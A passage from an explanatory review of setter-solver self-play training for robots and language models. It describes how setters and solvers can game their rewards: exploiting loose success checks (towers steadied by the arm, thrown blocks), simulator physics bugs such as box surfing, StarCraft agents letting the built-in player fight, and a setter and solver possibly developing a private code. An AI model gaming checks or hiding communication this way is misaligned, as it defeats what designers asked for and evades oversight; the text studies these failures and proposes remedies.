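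Chaining tasks together works the same way. Suppose the solver succeeds at one kind of task 70 per cent of the time and is rewarded only for completing a whole chain of them. A chain of four gives a success rate of 24 per cent. If the solver improves to 90 per cent on each task, a chain of thirteen gives 25 per cent, and at 99 per cent the setter needs a chain of 135 to keep the rate about the same. The solver becomes more reliable at this one kind of task, but the setter never has to propose a different kind.

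A setter with unlimited control over the success rate keeps its full reward, so it has no incentive to try other goals. The Alice that got stuck in one corner of a square did have an incentive to move, even if she could not find a better goal, because her reward disappeared once Bob could reach the corner.

The closest observed case comes from Bailey and colleagues, whose theorem-writing model drifted towards long conclusions made of statements joined by "or" when no third model judged their quality. The setter and solver had separate weights, so the decline did not depend on sharing them. Bailey and colleagues attribute it to a reward based only on solve rate, and say it appeared because they trained for longer than earlier studies. They do not show that the setter used the length of its conclusions to control the solve rate, which the tunnel-vision argument would require.

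### What happened in the software experiments

Wei and colleagues do not report that their setter learned to produce random failures or obfuscated code. Over 150 training steps, the model improved by 10.4 and 7.8 percentage points on two sets of real programming problems, and it outperformed a comparison model trained on bug descriptions and tests from human sources.

When the prompt simply asked for a bug, the setter tended to make trivial one-line changes, such as setting a variable to 1 instead of 0. The solver learned less from these than from the bugs that more detailed prompts produced. The solve-rate reward probably didn't cause this, since it would often have penalized the setter for such easy bugs.

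Another experiment removed the solve rate from the setter's reward, leaving 1 for a bug that passed the checks and −1 for one that did not. The solver ended up almost as good. Wei and colleagues suggest that a single noisy number gives the setter too little information about what makes a bug hard. If so, the setter had barely learned to control the solve rate, and the lack of exploitation in these runs is weak evidence that a setter would not exploit its reward if it trained for longer or could predict its reward better.

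### Keeping the setter from playing too well

In chess, more self-play is expected to produce a better player. Wei and colleagues conclude that in this game the setter should not be allowed to find its best strategy, and they propose three precautions:

- Base the tasks on large and varied real-world data, such as existing software projects.
- Keep the setter close to the behaviour that its initial instructions produce, and stop before it reaches the tunnel-vision strategy.
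- Do not use self-play to improve natural-language skills without continued exposure to current human language.

They did not test these precautions against a setter that was already exploiting its reward. Their comparison of prompts gives some support for the first precaution, since the solver learned most when some of the bugs came from undoing real changes in a project's history. But real data can also give the setter something to copy, as it did in the theorem-proving version of *CompassPlay*.

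The second precaution can be taken too far, to the point where the setter never changes. When Bailey and colleagues froze their setter, the solver soon learned all it could from the problems. Wei and colleagues similarly found that training only on bugs saved from earlier runs worked less well than continued self-play.

Bailey and colleagues let the setter keep learning but multiplied its solve-rate reward by a quality score from the third model, which they call the Guide. A theorem of suitable difficulty therefore received little reward if it was convoluted or irrelevant to the problem it was meant to help with. They wrote the Guide's instructions after reading many generated theorems and noting their flaws, so this safeguard relied on people recognising poor tasks first.

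The language precaution is also relevant to collusion. Wei and colleagues argue that many possible languages would work for two agents in a particular game, often more efficiently than a human one. The agents therefore have no reason to preserve ordinary language. Wei and colleagues are concerned with communication with people, but the same freedom could also let a setter and solver develop a private code.

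### Whether Alice could do the same

Alice has far less freedom than a setter that writes software. She cannot change the success check or Bob's body. In the repeat game, Bob starts from a fresh copy of the original state, so nothing Alice has hidden or scrambled obstructs him. If the simulator has no randomness, a good enough Bob could always succeed, so Alice cannot hold his success rate at a level that stays the same however skilled he becomes.

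Chance in the environment would weaken this protection, as in the example with the dice. Even then, the reward would not steer Alice towards a particular success rate. In Plappert and colleagues' game, a goal decided by a fair coin flip would earn her 3.5 points on average, while a goal that Bob always fails would earn her 6. Alice would prefer the coin flip only if Bob failed her other goals less than half the time.

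The reverse game gives Alice more control over Bob's situation because he starts where she stopped. In the maze of Sukhbaatar and colleagues, she can turn off the light so that he can see only the switch. This is a mild form of obfuscation because Bob can see how to undo it, which he could not if a setter scrambled a whole codebase.

The tunnel-vision strategy carries over more easily. Suppose Alice and Bob control a robot hand holding a Rubik's Cube, and Bob has to reproduce the pattern Alice leaves. Alice can make hard goals by twisting the cube at random, without knowing how to solve it. There are 12 possible quarter turns, so five turns allow almost 250,000 sequences. She could adjust the number of turns as Bob improved and ignore everything else in the room.

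But Alice cannot raise the difficulty forever, because she has to carry out every goal herself within her allotted steps. Any cube position can be reached from any other in at most 26 quarter turns, and a skilled Bob could eventually learn to handle them all. A setter that poses multiplication problems has no such limit, because it can write down two enormous numbers without having to multiply them.

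Comparing solvers from different stages of training on the same setter's goals can show whether the success rate depends on skill. If Bob's success on Alice's goals depended only on chance, a later Bob would do no better than an earlier one. Plappert and colleagues made this comparison with their matrix of saved agents, and later Bobs did better against the same Alice. At least some of her goals therefore required skills that Bob was still learning.

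## Exploiting the simulator and the success check

If a later version of Bob does better on the same goals, it has become better at passing the success check, the part of the program that decides whether Bob has reached a goal. Training rewards Bob only for passing this check, so Bob isn't penalized for errors the check doesn't measure, even if a person watching would call the attempt a failure.

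Designers often have good reason to leave details of the scene out of the success check, since Bob could almost never match a complex scene exactly. Published checks range from very loose to exact.

| World | Source | Bob succeeds when | What the check leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot arm, several objects | Plappert and colleagues | Every object is within 4 cm and 0.2 radians (11 degrees) of its target | The arm, and whether objects are still moving |
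| Robot arm, one cube | Jansonnie and colleagues | The cube is within 5 cm of its target | The same, and the cube's rotation |
| StarCraft | Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2017 | Bob has at least as many minerals, buildings and units of each type as Alice | Where they are, and any surplus |
| Swimming worm | Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2017 | The worm is within 0.3 of Alice's last location | Its joint angles |
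| Maze with a light switch | Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2017 | Everything visible matches | Whatever the dark hides |
| Four-legged ant | Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2018 | The ant comes within 0.25 of Alice's last location, measured horizontally, at any step | Height, posture and speed |
| Grid with a locked door | Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2018 | The whole grid matches exactly | Nothing |

The ant's success check is loose for the distances involved. During self-play the ant travelled at most 0.7 from its start, so Bob could pass the furthest goals by covering 0.45. He could also pass if he arrived on his back. Bob still learned to travel, covering average distances of 6 or more when Sukhbaatar and colleagues later gave him a few fixed goal signals.

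Ignoring posture can still produce odd results. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of accounts of unexpected behaviour in machine learning, describes a simulated humanoid trained without the usual restart when its torso drops too low. It fell over immediately and learned to glide along on its hips, with its feet hardly touching the ground. The two-legged walker in Du and colleagues' experiments, whose goals were also positions, similarly used its torso to reach a distant goal.

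The StarCraft check compares each total separately. Suppose Alice finishes with one barracks and 50 minerals. Bob fails if he has two barracks and 25 minerals, although his position may be stronger. He passes if he matches her totals, even if his workers are idle and far from the nearest minerals.

Alice doesn't always benefit from a gap in the check. Suppose a round of the repeat game in the maze begins with the light on. Alice opens the door, turns off the light and stops after 25 steps. Bob only has to match the dark view, so he ignores the door and turns off the light in 8 steps, and Alice earns nothing. If she had left the light on, Bob would have had to open the door too, and she could have earned a reward if he took longer than she did. A shortcut that works for only one kind of goal therefore pushes Alice towards other kinds, but if it works for every goal, she has no better alternative.

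### Why Bob can lose a point

In the robot-arm game of Plappert and colleagues, Bob gets 1 point as soon as an object reaches its target. He gets 5 more when all the objects are in place, which also ends his turn. If he moves an object off its target, he loses that point, so he can't earn more than 1 point per object in a turn.

Without this rule, Bob might do better by never finishing. Suppose a goal has two blocks, and Bob can nudge one into place and out again every 10 steps. In 200 steps he would collect 20 points, whereas solving the goal would earn 7 and end his turn. With the rule, each time he moves the block in and out, he gains a point and then loses one. Training discounts later rewards, so the loss counts slightly less than the gain. If the block stays in place for 5 steps, Bob comes out ahead by only about 0.01 points each time, compared with a full point for leaving it there.

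Nobody reports that Bob collected points this way, but agents elsewhere have found similar sources of repeated reward. For example, Dharna and colleagues describe StarCraft II agents that gained reward by exploiting shield regeneration.

### Success for an instant

Bob's turn ends as soon as all the objects are close enough to their targets, so the objects don't have to stay there. The targets also don't specify speed, so an object can pass the check while moving.

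Suppose the target is in the air, and Bob tosses a block that peaks 4 cm above the target. The block stays within 4 cm of the target for about a quarter of a second. Bob succeeds if the program checks at least four times a second and the block doesn't spin or drift too far.

Stacking allows a simpler shortcut. Bob can hold the top block 3 cm above its proper place and pass without letting go. If the held-out stacking tests use the same check, as they appear to, success with two blocks doesn't show that Bob can release a block without knocking over the tower. Taller towers are better evidence, because he normally has to release one block before fetching the next. Bob learned to stack more than three blocks to some degree, but not an arbitrary number.

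The five-goal episode gives Bob some reason to be careful. If he throws a block through its target and off the table, he will probably fail the next goal and lose his remaining turns. With two blocks, that could reduce his total reward by up to 28 points. This discourages the throw only if training credits the throw with rewards from later turns.

The rules allow these shortcuts, but Plappert and colleagues do not report how often Bob's objects were still moving, or still in the gripper, when his turn ended.

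### The tower that leans on the arm

By contrast, Alice steadying a tower with the robot's arm is a documented result. The goal lists each block's position and rotation but leaves out the arm, so Bob can't see that the arm was holding the tower up.

How much Bob has to work out depends on how far the tower leans. Suppose the blocks are 5 cm wide and lie flat, with the upper one 3 cm off centre. The upper block would fall without support, because its centre is beyond the edge of the block below. But if Bob builds a straight tower, his upper block is only 3 cm from its target, which is within the 4 cm the check allows, so he doesn't need the arm to hold it up.

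A hidden support matters more when the blocks tilt by more than 11 degrees, or when a taller tower leans by more than the check allows. Bob then has to find the support himself or learn it by imitating Alice. Even so, he may need to hold the tower for only an instant.

Whether this is a skill or an exploit depends on what the designers wanted. The physics is ordinary, and a person might steady a wobbly stack with a forearm in the same way, so the trick shows real skill in controlling objects. But someone who asks for a tower usually wants it to stay up after the robot leaves, so if the task is to build a tower, the trick exploits a gap in the check. Moving the arm away before checking would show whether the tower stands on its own.

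### Errors in the physics

A simulator may also allow actions that are impossible in the real world. The best-known cases in self-play come from *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019), in which Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues trained two teams to play hide-and-seek among movable boxes and ramps. Hiders earned 1 point when they were all out of sight and lost 1 when a seeker could see any of them, and seekers earned the opposite. Neither team proposes goals, so this is not a setter-solver game, but each team's new tactics force the other to learn.

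The hiders began building shelters after about 25 million rounds. After another 75 million, the seekers learned to use ramps to get over the walls, and within 10 million more the hiders were locking the ramps at the edge of the play area. Baker and colleagues thought this would be the last stage. But after 380 million rounds in total, the seekers learned to climb a locked ramp, step onto a box and ride it to the shelter. This "box surfing" worked because agents could push themselves along even when they were not touching the ground, and any box they had grabbed moved with them.

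Dharna and colleagues report that hiders also pushed ramps into a corner at an angle that sent the ramps through the wall and out of the seekers' reach. According to Packt Hub, a technology news site, seekers learned to launch themselves upwards by running at a wall with a ramp at a particular angle. OpenAI, which ran the study, said that agents quite often exploit an environment or its physics engine in unintended ways.

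The hiders defended against box surfing by locking all the boxes before building a shelter. This only partly worked, because small teams often ran out of time. In the setter-solver game, Bob cannot block a trick like box surfing, because he acts in his own copy of the world or after Alice has finished. He can only learn the trick himself or find another way to reach the goal.

Published accounts of setter-solver training with simulated robots do not report agents exploiting errors in the simulated physics. Plappert and colleagues come closest, writing on their project page that the policy learns to "exploit the environment dynamics (e.g. friction)" to move objects. But real tables also have friction, so this may describe an ordinary skill.

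The risk that Alice will exploit false physics is therefore an inference from other kinds of training, but a reasonable one, because the robot-arm game uses MuJoCo, the same physics engine as hide-and-seek. The program also moves the arm by constraining the gripper's position, which might let the simulated arm exert forces that a real arm could not. The lack of reports is weak evidence of safety, since none of these papers describes a systematic search of Alice's goals for impossible physics.

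Success rates alone might not reveal the problem. In another account collected by Dharna and colleagues, teams of StarCraft II agents learned to run out of the area where the training program controlled them. The game's built-in computer player then took over and fought for them. The researchers saw rewards rise and assumed that the agents were learning to fight.

### A demonstration under false physics

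Alice's demonstration shows that a goal is achievable in the simulator, but the goal may still be physically impossible. Suppose Alice discovers that a hard push at a certain angle forces one block partly inside another. Bob has the same starting state and the same faulty physics, so he can reach the overlapping position too. The goal also passes the validity checks, because an object has moved and everything is still on the table, even though no policy could reach it on a real table.

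Alice's reward could even favour such a goal. If the push works only at a precise angle, Bob will usually fail, and Alice will earn 6 points each time he does. Imitation would reduce this reward only if Bob could copy the trick, in which case he would have learned a useless skill.

The problem may be harder to control when the simulator is a neural network trained to predict how a world behaves. Dharna and colleagues describe an agent that trained inside such a model of the game Doom and found ways of moving that stopped monsters' fireballs from forming, which does not work in the real game. A setter trained in a model like this could demonstrate goals that are possible only because of the network's errors.

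### Stricter checks, limits and randomised physics

One possible remedy is to require the objects to stay in place for several steps after the arm has moved away. This would rule out thrown blocks and towers that the arm is steadying, but it would also rule out every goal with a block in the air, and lifting is one of the skills the designers wanted.

The success check could require the objects to stay still without requiring the arm to move away, which would still allow lifting goals. Alice's arrangement would have to pass the same test. Otherwise, she could end her turn with a tower halfway through falling and set a goal that Bob could never hold. Stricter checks also make success rarer, which makes learning harder. When Plappert and colleagues trained a policy directly on the held-out tasks, ignoring rotation and using a smaller table made the tasks easier.

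Limits on where agents or objects can go stop some exploits. In early versions of hide-and-seek, which had no boundaries, hiders could pick up a wall and run away behind it forever. Adding walls around the play area and a 10-point penalty for going too far outside it stopped the running, but the agents still found box surfing. The placement penalty in the robot-arm game also covers only the problems its designers anticipated.

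A limit can also encourage trivial behaviour. In the 2018 experiments, if the ant jumped too high, it lost 10 points and the episode ended. Sukhbaatar and colleagues say this penalty made the target task harder because the ant could get stuck in a policy of staying still to avoid it. The same penalty applied during self-play.

Another option is to randomise the physics by changing friction, weights or measurement noise from round to round, so that tricks that depend on exact values work less often. Alice and Bob still need the same values within a round, or her path may not work for him. Randomisation only helps against tricks that depend on the properties it changes. Box surfing would probably still work whatever the friction, because the flaw was in how agents could apply force to themselves.

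Plappert and colleagues randomised the number and sizes of objects in their largest experiment, but left randomised physics for a future transfer to real robots. *AsymDex* (2024), a study of two-handed robots without a setter, suggests that the amount of randomisation needed depends on the task. Observation noise was enough for easier tasks to work on real hardware, but twisting a lid also required action noise and other kinds of randomisation.

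### Trials on real robots

The 2021 robot-arm study took place entirely in simulation, partly because nobody can instantly reset a physical table to Alice's starting state. Plappert and colleagues suggested training both agents in simulation and then adapting Bob with randomised physics or data from real robots.

In 2024, Jansonnie and colleagues tested skills from self-play on a real Franka robot arm. Their Bob used a controller to combine several basic movements. After self-play, they froze the basic movements and trained a new controller in simulation for each test task. They then tried two tasks on the real arm and reported that the method transferred, so at least some of what Bob had learned from Alice's goals was useful under real physics.

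This appears to be the only published hardware trial of skills from setter-solver training. No such trial from 2025 or 2026 has come to light, and the recent work that Bailey and colleagues review applies the game to language models.

Among robots trained by other methods, transfer can vary greatly between tasks. *Vision-Language-Action Jump-Starting for Reinforcement Learning Robotic Agents* (2026) guided reinforcement learning with a model that turns images and instructions into robot actions. Without further training, the policies lifted a cube on a real robot in 70 per cent of trials and picked up and placed an object in 80 per cent, but turned a peg to the right orientation in only 20 per cent. These figures are rough because each task had only 20 trials, but they suggest that success at lifting does not guarantee success at more precise movements.

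Testing on a real robot can reveal errors in the simulator's physics but not a gap in the success check, since a tower leaning on a real arm would still pass. Jansonnie and colleagues' trial also used tasks that people had designed, so it does not show how many of Alice's own goals were possible on a real table. Replaying a sample of Alice's recorded paths on a physical arm would test that more directly.
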